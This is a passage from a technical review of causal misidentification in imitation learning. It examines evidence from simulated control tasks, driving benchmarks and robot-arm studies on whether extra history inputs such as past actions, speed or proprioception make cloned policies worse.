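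The training loss itself is another cause. For ACT, the loss is an error in the predicted actions. For Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA, it measures how well the network removes noise added to a recorded action sequence, averaged over many noise levels. The action the robot executes comes from a series of these denoising steps. Cowling scored 700 intermediate versions from 70 training runs and found that held-out loss and action error can move in opposite directions. During training, the held-out loss of Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA rose to between two and about five times its initial value, while their action error stayed level or fell by up to 29 percent. Stopping at the lowest held-out loss would have ended each of these runs a tenth of the way through.

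Here the loss rises while the predicted actions improve, the reverse of the brake-light case, even though no input has changed. So for a policy of this type, a developer can't tell from a loss curve alone that an extra input is to blame. The developer needs to compare policies that differ only in their input, with the same data, network design, training loss and test conditions. The first two policies in the CARLA table nearly meet these conditions. When Wen and colleagues added history, the held-out loss and the share of completed trips both fell, while the loss on the frames where the action changes rose, as expected if the policy was copying.

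The arms that never moved in Cowling's experiments are a less certain example. The human eventually moved in every demonstration, so no held-out frame shows an arm that has failed to start. The closest frames are the idle moments before the human's first movement, where holding still is the correct prediction. A policy that has learned to stay at rest whenever it is at rest scores well on those frames but never moves. When Cowling cut the idle moments from the training data, Diffusion Policy went from 2 successes in 40 attempts to 34 in 70, although its held-out scores looked slightly worse.

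This resembles the brake light because the arm's stillness results from the policy's own inaction. But Cowling changed the data, not the inputs, so the experiment can't show which input the policy relied on. Lighting also affected the results. The laboratory was dimmer during the tests than during the recordings. Diffusion Policy trained on the full recordings started in 2 of 50 attempts in dim light, and the same policies started in 16 of 50 in brighter light. Cowling proposes a more direct offline test that would give each policy the opening frames of held-out demonstrations and check whether its predicted actions would move the arm within the first second.

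## What did the 2019 experiments on causal misidentification find?

In five simulated tasks, de Haan and colleagues compared policies that differed in little except whether their observations included the previous action, which served as a stand-in for the brake light. In every task, the clone that received the previous action did worse than a clone trained on the same demonstrations without it. Training on many more demonstrations closed the gap in some tasks but not in others.

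### The tasks and the experts

In MountainCar, a car at the bottom of a valley has to reach the top of a hill. Its engine is too weak to climb directly, so the car must first roll partway up the opposite slope to gain speed. At each time step, the policy observes the car's position and velocity and chooses to push left, push right or do nothing. Each step subtracts one point from the score and an attempt ends after 200 steps, so a car that never reaches the top scores −200.

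Hopper is a one-legged robot in the physics simulator MuJoCo that has to hop forward without falling over. The policy observes 11 numbers and outputs three continuous values that drive the robot's joints. The other three tasks are the Atari video games Pong (table tennis), Enduro (a car race) and UpNDown (a drive over hilly roads). In these games, the policy receives two consecutive screen images and picks one of the joystick's actions.

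The experts were programs that had learned each task by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with a reward. De Haan and colleagues trained them with a different standard algorithm for each kind of task (DQN for MountainCar, TRPO for Hopper and PPO for the Atari games), then recorded what they did. A program can supply hundreds of thousands of recorded steps, and, unlike with a human driver, the researchers know exactly what it bases its actions on.

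### The CONFOUNDED and ORIGINAL conditions

Each task came in two versions. In the version called CONFOUNDED, the observation included the expert's previous action. For MountainCar and Hopper, this action was added to the list of numbers that made up the observation, and the learner wasn't given its position. For the Atari games, it appeared as a small white digit in a corner of the screen. When the clone was run, the added input showed the clone's own previous action.

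The ORIGINAL version replaces the previous action with random noise in MountainCar and Hopper and leaves the Atari images unchanged. Both versions use the same demonstrations and network design.

The noise gives both networks the same number of inputs, so if the CONFOUNDED clone does worse, the number of inputs can't be the reason. In the simplified code that de Haan and colleagues released for MountainCar, the CONFOUNDED clone's third input is the previous action, coded as 0, 1 or 2. The other clone's third input is chosen at random from those three numbers at every step. Each network has two hidden layers of 50 units, which is tiny by current standards.

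The control for the Atari games is weaker than the one for MountainCar. The ORIGINAL images have no digit at all, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of an informative digit from the effect of having any digit on the screen. A random digit would have been a closer match to the noise in MountainCar. It seems very unlikely that a meaningless digit would ruin a game of Pong, but the experiment doesn't rule it out. The ORIGINAL images also reveal roughly what the last action was, because two consecutive images of Pong show which way the paddle has just moved, but the digit makes that information much easier to read.

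In MountainCar, the previous action is a good predictor of the next one. De Haan and colleagues estimated that, taken alone, the velocity carries 0.71 bits of information about the expert's action, the previous action 0.65 and the position 0.38. (A choice among three equally likely actions has 1.58 bits.) So the previous action, a nuisance variable, predicts the expert's action better than position, one of the two true causes. But a clone that only repeated its last push would keep pushing in one direction and never build up the speed it needs.

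### What the clones earned

With more demonstrations, the ORIGINAL clones' reward approached the expert's. The CONFOUNDED clones either needed many more demonstrations to do as well or never did. The datasets ranged from 100 to 5,000 recorded steps in MountainCar, from 100 to 300,000 in Hopper and from 10,000 to 800,000 in Pong. Rewards were averaged over five runs.

An earlier version of the study, which de Haan and colleagues presented at a workshop in 2018, gives more detail about how the clones improved with more data in each task. It covered MountainCar, Hopper and a two-legged walking robot called Walker2d. The CONFOUNDED clones improved much more slowly than the ORIGINAL ones in MountainCar and Hopper, and didn't improve at all in Walker2d, even with 300,000 recorded steps. The 2019 paper dropped Walker2d and added the Atari games.

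For the Atari games, de Haan and colleagues also give rewards as numbers. The last two columns are for clones that received a compressed version of the screen images. A separate network, called a variational autoencoder, reduced each observation to 30 numbers.

| Game | ORIGINAL | CONFOUNDED | ORIGINAL, compressed | CONFOUNDED, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 15.0 | −4.0 | 12.3 | −4.0 |
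| Enduro | 39.5 | 30.5 | 36.7 | 28.2 |
| UpNDown | 80.9 | 24.8 | 54.5 | 24.0 |

A game of Pong ends when one side has 21 points, and the reward is the difference between the two scores. The ORIGINAL clone therefore won about 21 to 6 on average, and the CONFOUNDED clone lost about 17 to 21. The digit reduced the clone's reward by 69 percent in UpNDown but only 23 percent in Enduro. These figures have no measure of spread, so the Enduro result is the least secure of the three.

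Compression lowered the reward of the ORIGINAL clones somewhat, but they still did much better than the CONFOUNDED clones, so the effect doesn't depend on the clone reading the digit directly from the screen. Similarly, when de Haan and colleagues encoded the car's state in MountainCar as ten numbers for the workshop version, the CONFOUNDED clone still did worse.

### Why more demonstrations can help

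In the toy model of the brake light, the camera is sometimes wrong. The light therefore improves the best possible prediction, and even unlimited recordings lead the clone to rely on it. MountainCar is different. In the code by de Haan and colleagues, the expert receives only the position and the velocity, and the clone receives both of them exactly. Once those two numbers are known, the previous action adds nothing, so

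H(A|X,N) = H(A|X).

A clone with enough data and a large enough network could predict the expert's actions just as well without the previous action. The previous action helps only until the network has fully learned how the expert's choice depends on position and velocity. With 100 recorded steps, that rule is hard to learn, while repeating the previous action is easy to learn and usually right. This shortcut becomes less useful as the number of recorded steps grows.

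This would explain why the gap closed in some tasks, but de Haan and colleagues did not test it, and it does not account for the lack of improvement in Walker2d. Perhaps 300,000 steps were still too few for that robot, or the policy learned the shortcut early in training and never unlearned it.

### Was the held-out loss really lower?

In Pong, the CONFOUNDED clone had a lower validation loss than the ORIGINAL clone but earned less reward. De Haan and colleagues report the same for Walker2d in the workshop version. For the other tasks, they claim only that differences in training or validation loss do not account for the difference in reward.

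De Haan and colleagues also write that all the policies reached near-zero validation error, but their plots make this doubtful. The lowest axis label for Pong is 0.50, so the validation loss appears to stay well above zero. For Enduro the labels go up to 7. A policy that gave equal probability to all 18 Atari joystick actions would have a loss of only 2.9, so some of the Enduro clones confidently predicted the wrong actions on recordings they had not seen. This is ordinary overfitting, presumably in the clones trained on the fewest demonstrations. The training loss did come close to zero in many cases.

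The Pong result still holds despite this, because it requires only that the CONFOUNDED clone have a lower loss, not a loss of zero. But at the left-hand end of the reward curves, where demonstrations are scarce, both clones probably overfit, and the CONFOUNDED one also has a misleading input to overfit to. The results with large datasets are therefore better evidence of causal misidentification than those with small ones.

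### GAIL was not affected

An appendix to the paper shows training results for another method, Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning (GAIL), with and without the previous action. GAIL, which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016, trains a policy network that acts in the simulator and a discriminator network that learns to distinguish the policy's observation-action pairs from the expert's. The policy learns by trial and error to produce pairs that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. GAIL therefore compares what happens when the policy acts with what happened when the expert did, rather than testing whether the policy would have predicted the expert's action in the expert's situation.

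On Hopper, the two training curves did not differ significantly, and de Haan and colleagues conclude that causal confusion is not an issue for GAIL. One of the paper's reviewers suggested that this is because a policy that relies on the wrong cause ends up in different states from the expert, and the discriminator detects the difference. In the driving example, a clone that waits for the brake light would keep producing scenes with a pedestrian ahead and no braking. The expert's recordings contain no such scenes, so the discriminator would easily identify them, and the policy would have to change.

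If this is right, the extra input is harmful only when training never includes the learner's own behavior. Results with DAgger, which also trains on situations that the learner's own actions lead to, are consistent with this. De Haan and colleagues ran DAgger on the CONFOUNDED versions of two tasks, and it eventually reached rewards comparable to those of an ORIGINAL clone. It needed hundreds of expert labels in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper.

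The GAIL finding rests on Hopper alone. Standard versions of GAIL can't handle discrete actions, so de Haan and colleagues didn't run it on MountainCar, and on the Atari games it never did better than chance. A difference may also exist even if it isn't statistically significant, particularly on a task where rewards vary a lot from run to run. GAIL also needed about 1,500 episodes of practice on Hopper to match the result that the paper's own repair method reached in tens of episodes.

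### Two names for one failure

The 2018 workshop paper calls the failure "causal confusion", and the 2019 paper kept that phrase in its title. However, de Haan and colleagues call it "causal misidentification" in the abstract that NeurIPS published. Some copies of the full paper use "causal confusion" throughout. Both terms have the same definition.

"Causal misidentification" is the more exact term, but "causal confusion" has been more popular. The latter appears in the full titles of *OREO* (2021) and *GABRIL* (2025), two later methods for preventing the failure. Both were also tested on confounded versions of Atari games, so the planted indicator has remained a standard test.

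The term "causal confusion" has since broadened. *GABRIL* distinguishes causal confusion across the parts of an image from causal confusion over time, which it calls the copycat problem, and its method is not designed for the second kind. However, the digit in the 2019 experiments is misleading because of a correlation over time, between one action and the next. Two papers that both report progress on causal confusion may therefore be addressing different failures.

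### What a planted input can show

The experiments show that the effect can occur and can be large. They are much less informative about how often it occurs, because de Haan and colleagues chose an input that they expected to cause it. In the workshop version, they explain that they looked for tasks where good actions vary smoothly over time, because the previous action would then be an effective nuisance variable.

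The planted input was also extreme, because it gave the network the exact previous action in a fixed place. Most inputs that reflect earlier behavior, such as a car's speed or a blurred view of the dashboard, do so indirectly, and the network has to infer the action from them. One reviewer asked de Haan and colleagues whether the problem arises mostly because people add past actions to the input, and so could be fixed by leaving them out. They argue that the added action stands in for other sources of knowledge about the past, such as a policy's memory. That is plausible, but these experiments did not include a policy with a memory.

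Memory can also fill gaps in the present observation. In MountainCar, the added previous action could not help in this way, because position and velocity were already all that the expert used. The experiment therefore measures the harm from such an input without its usual benefit. In a real system, the net harm could be smaller, or the input could even improve the policy.

Finally, all the experts were programs. In MountainCar, the previous action was certainly a nuisance variable, because the expert program never received it. Human drivers, however, react with a delay and can't move a foot between pedals instantly, so what they did a moment ago partly determines what they do now. For a clone of a human driver, the previous action may be both a real cause and a dangerous shortcut.

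## How strong is the evidence from realistic driving?

De Haan and colleagues deliberately added the nuisance variable to their own experiments. They rely on three driving studies by other researchers for their claim that causal misidentification "occurs commonly in natural imitation learning settings". They write that more information led to worse results in all three studies, but only one reports a comparison of policies with and without the extra information. The other two describe the danger and explain how the designers avoided it.

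### Past positions in Grand Theft Auto V

The comparison comes from *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*, by Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019). They trained policies to drive in Grand Theft Auto V, a video game with nearly photorealistic streets. The expert was the game's own navigation system, and they recorded 2.5 million frames of it driving 1,000 random routes. They occasionally added noise to its actions so the recordings would also show how to recover from errors. The policies chose among nine actions, which combined left, straight or right with fast, slow or stop.

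Every policy in the comparison received the view from a dashboard camera and an overhead sketch of the vehicles and pedestrians that a separate network had detected in that view. In some versions, the sketch also showed the car's own past positions or a coarse road map. The top of the sketch pointed either in the direction of travel or north.

Wang and colleagues tested the policies in eight locations not in the training data, two on highways and six at urban intersections. Each policy drove ten times in each location, for about ten minutes of game time. If the car got stuck or stood still for 30 seconds, the game's navigation system took over, which counted as an intervention.

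| Top of sketch | Extra input | Perplexity | Distance between interventions | Interventions per 100 m | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of travel | none | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |
| North | none | 0.969 | 235.85 | 1.70 ± 1.14 | 2.46 ± 2.18 |
| Direction of travel | past positions | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
| North | past positions | 0.853 | 96.70 | 2.56 ± 0.98 | 6.60 ± 6.32 |
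| Direction of travel | road map | 1.010 | 218.94 | 2.99 ± 4.49 | 4.12 ± 4.42 |
| North | road map | 0.975 | 213.79 | 1.92 ± 3.37 | 3.46 ± 4.02 |

Perplexity here is a loss on held-out data, so a lower value means the policy predicts the expert better. Perplexity as usually defined can't fall below 1, so these figures are presumably the average logarithmic loss itself. With the direction of travel at the top, adding past positions reduced the loss by 16 percent, but the distance between interventions fell by 46 percent and collisions nearly doubled. With north at the top, the loss fell by 12 percent, but the distance fell by 59 percent and there were 2.7 times as many collisions.

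The strength of this evidence depends on what the ± figures measure, which the paper does not specify. The first increase in collisions is more than four times its standard error if the figures are standard deviations across all 80 drives, but only 1.4 times if they are standard deviations across the eight locations. In either case, they don't include the variation between networks trained from different random starting points. The two orientations gave similar results, which makes a fluke less likely. However, even the policies without extra inputs drove poorly, colliding about every 30 to 40 meters.

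According to the table's caption, adding a road map improved the evaluation on recordings, but the perplexities were slightly worse in both orientations. All the driving measures got worse too, though only by a little compared with the spreads. If the harm is real, it doesn't fit the brake-light pattern, because a policy that relies on a misleading shortcut should predict the recordings better, and these policies didn't. The network may have failed to learn how to use the map. So worse driving after adding an input isn't enough to diagnose causal misidentification.

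De Haan and colleagues reprint only two of these rows, with and without past positions when the direction of travel is at the top. They call the results strong evidence that causal misidentification is prevalent in realistic settings. The rows are good evidence that it can happen without a planted indicator, but they cover only one kind of input in one game.

Wang and colleagues give a different explanation, that behavioral cloning is prone to overfitting to the expert's data distribution. But the loss on unseen recordings improved, so the problem they describe is closer to covariate shift than to ordinary overfitting. They did not test whether the policy was copying its earlier movement, which they could have done by altering the past positions and checking how the chosen action changed. They expected past positions and maps to be very useful with other training methods, such as reinforcement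 learning.

### What the other reports measured

Wang and colleagues support their explanation by citing *Off-Road Obstacle Avoidance through End-to-End Learning*, which is also one of the three studies behind the claim that the problem is common. In it, LeCun, Muller and colleagues describe a 50-centimeter off-road truck that learned to steer around obstacles from recordings of a human operator. Its network received one pair of camera images at a time. Several successive images would have made nearby obstacles easier to detect, but they would also have shown how fast the truck was already turning. Steering changes slowly, so the current rate of turn is an excellent predictor of the next steering angle. LeCun and colleagues concluded that a network trained on several successive images would just continue the current turn, and the robot would drive in circles.

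They report no test of such a network. An earlier technical report on the same robot, Net-Scale Technologies' *Autonomous Off-Road Vehicle Control Using End-to-End Learning* (2004), explains that the team had planned to use two consecutive frames but decided against it before the supervised training. The team measured the performance of the single-image network, which chose the wrong steering category out of three for 35.8 percent of test frames but still avoided most obstacles. The argument predates the brake-light example by about 15 years, and later experiments with history make it plausible. But it is a prediction, so the study can't count as a case where more information led to worse results.

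The third study is *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018), from the self-driving car company Waymo. Its policy learned from about 60 days of human driving and received an overhead picture of the road and traffic, with a trail of up to eight seconds of the car's own past positions. Bansal and colleagues warn that a network can "cheat" by extending this trail. For example, it might learn to stop at a stop sign only when the trail shows the car already slowing down, and would then never stop when it drove itself.

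The stop sign is a hypothetical example, like the brake light. To prevent the problem, the researchers hid the past positions in half of the training examples for all five versions of the policy they compared. The simplest version had a lower prediction error than the final one but drove much worse. These two versions take the same inputs but differ in their training data and loss functions, so comparing them doesn't measure the harm from past positions. The final version also drove a real car. The study shows that experienced engineers took the risk seriously, but it doesn't show how large the risk was.

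De Haan and colleagues cite a fourth study, published after the original three, as confirmation. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained policies in the CARLA simulator to control steering, throttle and brake from a camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command. Some cars stopped, for example at a red light, and never started again, which the researchers call the inertia problem. In the recordings of the expert's driving, a stationary car almost always stays still in the next frame, so a speed of zero strongly predicts that the expert will not accelerate.

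Codevilla and colleagues counted the trips that failed because the car had stood still, without using the throttle, for at least the last eight seconds. The share of such failures rose as they increased the training data from 2 to 100 hours. In the clearest case, an empty town with unfamiliar streets and weather, 4 percent of trips ran out of time with 10 hours of training data and 42 percent with 100 hours. When only the streets or only the weather was unfamiliar, timeouts in the empty town did not increase. So although more demonstrations weakened a shortcut in some of the 2019 experiments, they can strengthen it if the added recordings are mostly similar to the existing ones.

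This study measures a real failure, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the speed input either, because every policy received the speed. The researchers added a second training task, in which the network also had to estimate the car's speed from the image. In the hardest conditions, this raised the share of completed trips from 66 to 90 percent in empty streets, but only from 54 to 56 percent in regular traffic. The improvement is consistent with their explanation, but a car that fails to recognize a green light in an unfamiliar town would also stand still, whether or not it received its speed as an input. Removing that input might not have identified the cause, because a car that doesn't know its speed can't easily judge when to brake.

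| Study | Extra input | What the researchers measured | Comparison with and without the input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Theft Auto V | past positions | held-out loss and simulated driving | yes |
| Off-road robot | several successive images | performance with single images only | no |
| ChauffeurNet | past positions | effect of other training changes | no |
| CARLA, 2019 | speed | failures to restart | no |

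The later CARLA experiment by Wen and colleagues, which compared policies with and without six earlier observations, is better evidence than the last three rows.

### Tests with recordings of human drivers

The experts in Grand Theft Auto V and CARLA were programs, whereas nuPlan, a benchmark for driving policies, uses about 1,300 hours of recorded human driving from four cities. Each test starts from a recorded situation, and the policy then drives a simulated car for 15 seconds. The other road users either repeat their recorded movements or react to the car according to a simple rule. The closed-loop score runs from 0 to 100 and combines measures such as safety, progress and compliance with traffic rules. A separate open-loop score measures how closely the planned path matches the human driver's.

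Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving*, used nuPlan to test what information a policy should receive about its own car. All their policies received a map and the positions of other road users. The simplest one received nothing else except its own car's position and heading. The next three added the car's speed, acceleration and steering angle one at a time, and another version received its past motion.

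| Information about the car itself | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score, others replayed | Closed-loop score, others react |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and heading | 81.1 | 86.0 | 79.4 |
| Also speed | 86.4 | 81.3 | 75.8 |
| Also acceleration | 87.7 | 81.8 | 74.5 |
| Also steering angle | 88.5 | 83.3 | 77.5 |
| Past motion | 90.3 | 61.0 | 59.9 |

The policy with past motion matched the human recordings best and drove worst by a wide margin. On a second set of scenarios, chosen for difficulty, it again scored much higher than the simplest policy in open loop and much lower in closed loop. Cheng and colleagues suggest that it extrapolates from the car's past motion without learning what caused it. This is the closest match in realistic driving to the brake-light pattern, because the demonstrations come from people and the same comparison shows both better imitation and worse driving.

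The harm from speed, acceleration and steering angle is less certain. Another table in the same paper appears to give results for the policy with all three, but its score with reacting traffic is 74.8 there instead of 77.5, so differences of two or three points may be noise. In one left turn, changing only the steering angle given to the policy, from 0.15 to 0.5 radians, made the planned path leave the road. This shows that the policy relied heavily on that input, but it is only one situation, and some change in the plan would be reasonable if the car's wheels had really turned that far.

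The result also depends on the rest of the training. The policies in the table learned from recordings in which the researchers had randomly shifted the car's starting state and then recentered the scene around it, to teach them to recover from small deviations. Without this step, adding speed and acceleration raised the closed-loop score with replayed traffic from 71.9 to 80.7, but with it, the same addition lowered the score from 86.0 to 81.8. The shifted examples improved the simplest policy by 14 points and the policy with speed and acceleration by only one. Adding past motion lowered the score with or without the shifted examples; without them, the policy that received it scored 65.8.

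### Current driving models

Later work on nuPlan found harm from similar inputs. *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance* (2025) introduced Diffusion Planner, which plans a car's path much as Diffusion Policy plans a robot arm's movements. Diffusion Planner leaves out the car's speed and acceleration because earlier studies had found that this improved closed-loop driving. Adding them back, along with the car's turning rate, lowered the score from 89.2 to 78.7. Removing the car's current state altogether also lowered the score, from 89.2 to 81.1.

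Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *DriveMLP*, varied the training method as well as the inputs. They used behavioral cloning to train a small network and a transformer, which is a more complex type of network, each with and without the car's speed, acceleration, steering angle and turning rate. Then they trained the small network by reinforcement learning in a simulator. The policy drove the car itself and earned more reward the closer it stayed to the human's recorded position and speed.

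The next table shows nuPlan results for inputs of this kind, with the other road users replayed. The test scenarios differ between planners, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Planner and training | Score without the extra readings | Score with them |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 planner, cloned from unaltered recordings | 71.9 | 80.7 |
| 2023 planner, cloned with shifted starting states | 86.0 | 81.8 |
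| Diffusion Planner, cloned | 89.2 | 78.7 |
| DriveMLP network, cloned | 54.9 | 53.6 |
| Transformer, cloned | 61.3 | 54.8 |
| DriveMLP network, trained in closed loop | 78.8 | 90.4 |

The last row fits Wang and colleagues' expectation that information about the car's own motion would be useful with other training methods. Like the earlier results with GAIL and DAgger, it suggests that such inputs do harm only when training doesn't include the policy's own driving. Canevaro and colleagues offer the same interpretation as a hypothesis.

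Their cloned policies are weak evidence for it, because both drove far worse than Diffusion Planner, and a drop of 1.3 points for the small network may mean nothing. Their comparison and the one for Diffusion Planner show that the extra readings made a cloned policy drive worse. The other half of the pattern is that the policy predicts the human better, and neither comparison shows this because neither includes an error on held-out recordings. All six rows come from the same benchmark, so a peculiarity of its simulator or scoring could affect them all.

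Evidence from outside nuPlan is thinner. *Beyond Planning* (2026) tested a driving system called DIVA, which leaves out the car's acceleration and certain estimates of its motion called central differences. A central difference estimates how fast something is changing at one moment from the measurements just before and just after it. In a recording, the later measurement may already reflect the action that the policy is supposed to predict, but on the road that measurement doesn't exist yet. Restoring both kinds of input left the scores on recordings indistinguishable from before but made the car drive worse in closed loop. The experiment doesn't show which kind was responsible, but it does show that extra inputs can make driving worse without visibly improving scores on recordings.

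*GAD-Generative Learning for HD Map-Free Autonomous Driving* (2024), by contrast, found that a planner without past motion as an input failed the closed-loop turning test. Including past motion also improved the score on recordings, as usual. The researchers considered target speed more important than past motion for closed-loop success. The test covered only lane keeping and turning, so it is weaker evidence than the nuPlan comparisons, but it is still a reason not to assume that history is harmful in every driving system.

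Other recent studies measure how much a policy relies on its own motion, but not whether that reliance does harm. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) tested a driving model that writes out its reasoning before it plans a path, removing one input at a time and measuring how far the planned path moved. On 120 recorded clips, removing the car's past motion changed the plan along the direction of travel about ten times as much as blanking the cameras. The ratio was about twelve on another 120 clips with unusual events, such as roadworks and dense pedestrian traffic. For sideways movement, the cameras mattered much more.

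That imbalance is worrying in a model that should brake for what it sees. However, if the model gets its speed from past motion, removing that input would greatly change how far ahead even a very good driver's plan reached. The test also compared plans on recordings and never let the model drive. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) describes the car's own state as a shortcut and proposes a network that depends on it less, but its planning results also come from recordings.

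### Has a dashboard light ever misled a real car?

None of these studies reports such a case. The planners tested on nuPlan couldn't make that mistake, because they receive maps and lists of detected objects instead of images of the dashboard. But they also receive speed, acceleration, steering angle and past positions, which carry similar information about what the driver has just done.

None of the researchers tested a real car on the road both with and without such an input. The off-road robot was real, but it never drove with several successive images. Bansal and colleagues' car was real, but its policy had learned with the past positions hidden half the time. The nuPlan recordings come from real streets, but every test drive takes place in a simulator and lasts 15 seconds. A direct comparison on the road would require putting a car under the control of a policy that the researchers expect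 to fail, so it's not surprising that they use simulators.

The claim that the problem is common has better support now than in 2019, at least for past motion in driving policies trained by behavioral cloning. Wang and colleagues, Wen and colleagues, and Cheng and colleagues all found, in three different simulators, that adding past motion to the inputs improved predictions but worsened driving. But we can't estimate from these results how often the problem occurs, because researchers tend to test inputs they already suspect and have little to report when an input turns out to be harmless. Developers who find a harmful input may also remove it, as Diffusion Planner's designers did, so the failure could be common during development but rare in the systems people eventually use.

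## When does an extra input do no harm, or help?

Adding the expert's previous action to a clone's input does not always make the clone worse. Spencer and colleagues repeated experiments from earlier papers, including one by de Haan and colleagues, that had found cloning weak. They report "reasonable results" after optimizing the networks more thoroughly and trying other kinds of network. They also trained clones with and without the previous action on seven simulated tasks, using 25 expert demonstrations for each.

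| Task | Expert | Clone without previous action | Clone with previous action |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 ± 0 | 500 ± 0 | 500 ± 0 |
| Acrobot | −71.7 ± 11.5 | −78.4 ± 14.2 | −80.0 ± 18.0 |
| MountainCar | −99.6 ± 10.9 | −107.8 ± 16.4 | −105.4 ± 16.6 |
| Reacher | −4.4 ± 1.3 | −4.9 ± 2.4 | −4.5 ± 1.4 |
| HalfCheetah | 4515 ± 111 | 4388 ± 495 | 4338 ± 792 |
| Walker2d | 5496 ± 89 | 5349 ± 634 | 4451 ± 1491 |
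| Ant | 4186 ± 1081 | 3353 ± 1801 | 2919 ± 1968 |

Higher rewards are better in every task. In the first five tasks, the previous action made almost no difference. In MountainCar, where de Haan and colleagues had found clear harm, the clone with the previous action did slightly better. Walker2d differs most from the earlier work. In the 2018 workshop paper, the clones that received the previous action did not improve even with 300,000 recorded steps, but here such a clone earned 81 percent of the expert's reward after only 25 demonstrations.

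In two tasks, the average reward was still lower with the previous action as an input, by 17 percent in Walker2d and 13 percent in Ant. If the spreads are standard deviations over the seven training runs, those differences are about 1.5 and 0.4 times their standard errors, so either could be due to chance. The spread in Walker2d also more than doubled, which suggests that a few runs went badly while others were fine.

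Of the five tasks that de Haan and colleagues used in 2019, the table also includes only MountainCar. Spencer and colleagues cloned the Hopper expert, but only without the previous action, and they did not test the Atari games. They report no held-out losses for these clones either.

It's also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better training. For the walking and running robots, Spencer and colleagues used two hidden layers of 512 units and 20 million optimization steps. Their MountainCar network had one hidden layer of 64 units, so it was no larger than the network in de Haan and colleagues' released code. An expert attempt at MountainCar lasts about 100 steps, so 25 demonstrations contain about 2,500 steps, well inside the range de Haan and colleagues tested. The table has no results for weaker training or other amounts of data, so we can't use it to separate the two explanations.

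The MountainCar result fits the earlier explanation that the previous action becomes redundant there once the network has learned the expert's rule. Spencer and colleagues consider these benchmarks too easy to show the failures that engineers see in real driving, although they dispute that causal confusion explains those failures.

### Robot arms that benefit from memory

Spencer and colleagues point out that a policy often needs its past actions to move smoothly. Human demonstrations add another reason to include history, because a person's next movement may depend on what they were just doing. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) tested this on robot arms that people had operated remotely with smartphones. It compared a policy that receives only the present observation with a recurrent network, which carries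 a memory from one step to the next. The memory restarts every ten steps and the arm receives 20 commands per second, so the memory covers at most half a second.

The next table gives success rates on the three hardest simulated tasks. In Square, the arm puts a square nut on a rod. In Transport, two arms pass a hammer between them. In Tool Hang, the arm assembles a frame and hangs a wrench on it. Some policies received the exact positions of the objects, and others received camera images.

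| Task and operators | Positions, no memory | Positions, memory | Images, no memory | Images, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, proficient | 78.7% | 84.0% | 62.0% | 82.0% |
| Square, mixed skill | 52.7% | 78.0% | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| Transport, proficient | 17.3% | 71.3% | 55.3% | 72.0% |
| Transport, mixed skill | 11.3% | 65.3% | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Tool Hang, proficient | 29.3% | 19.3% | 20.0% | 67.3% |

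Memory helped in nine of the ten comparisons, often by a lot. The exception is Tool Hang with exact positions. The comparisons change the type of network as well as its input, so some of the gain may come from the recurrent network itself. Still, they are good evidence that history doesn't have to ruin a cloned policy and can be very useful when the expert is a person.

These results depend on how the researchers chose among the saved versions of each policy. They ran every version in the simulator and reported the best success rate. A developer who chose by validation loss would have seen much lower success rates. In a separate test with more validation data, the best version of the memory policy succeeded in 80.7 percent of attempts at Square, while the version with the lowest validation loss succeeded in 2.7 percent. For Transport, the figures were 64.0 and 0.7 percent.

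### Velocities and joint readings

Mandlekar and colleagues then gave the memory policy more information about the robot itself. By default, it received the position and orientation of the robot's hand and the positions of its fingers. They added the velocities of the hand and fingers in one version, and the angles and velocities of the arm's joints in another.

| Task and operators | Other input | Default | With hand and finger velocities | With joint readings |
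|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, proficient | positions | 84.0% | 42.7% | 39.3% |
| Square, mixed skill | positions | 78.0% | 16.0% | 15.3% |
| Transport, proficient | positions | 71.3% | 8.7% | 10.0% |
| Transport, mixed skill | positions | 65.3% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Square, proficient | images | 82.0% | 64.7% | 58.0% |
| Square, mixed skill | images | 76.7% | 46.7% | 47.3% |
| Transport, proficient | images | 72.0% | 64.7% | 70.7% |
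| Transport, mixed skill | images | 42.0% | 10.0% | 16.7% |

Every addition lowered the success rate. Policies that use images lost a smaller share of their success than policies that use exact positions, both with proficient operators and with operators of mixed skill. The image policies still lost 2 to 29 percent of their success with proficient operators and 38 to 76 percent with operators of mixed skill.

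Copying could explain these results. The policy mainly outputs how far the hand should move from its present position, so the hand's velocity is close to a record of the last action. But the policy with memory already receives the hand's position at successive steps, and a network can compute the velocity from those. Adding velocity as an input mainly makes that information easier to use, much as the white digit did in Pong.

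The added readings clearly did harm, but the cause is unclear. Mandlekar and colleagues suspect that the policies overfit to information that the tasks don't require. They did not compare held-out losses with and without the added readings, or test whether the policies were copying. A difference in numerical scale is another possible cause, since Park and Levine found that scale alone can change a policy's performance.

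### A memorized path

Some readings do harm only when the robot's surroundings change. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025) studied proprioception in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* Proprioception is a robot's measurements of its own position, such as joint angles and the location of its hand. They trained π0, a predecessor of π0.5, to put a pen into a pen holder. In all 300 demonstrations, the table was 80 centimeters high and the holder stood in the same place. They then changed the table's height and gave each policy 30 attempts.

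| Input or change to training | Table at 72 cm | Table at 80 cm | Table at 90 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and the robot's own position | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Same, with the height reading shifted to match the table | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Same, with random errors of up to 5 cm in the height reading during training | 24 | 30 | 11 |
| Images only | 30 | 30 | 17 |
| Images only, from wider wrist cameras | 30 | 30 | 29 |

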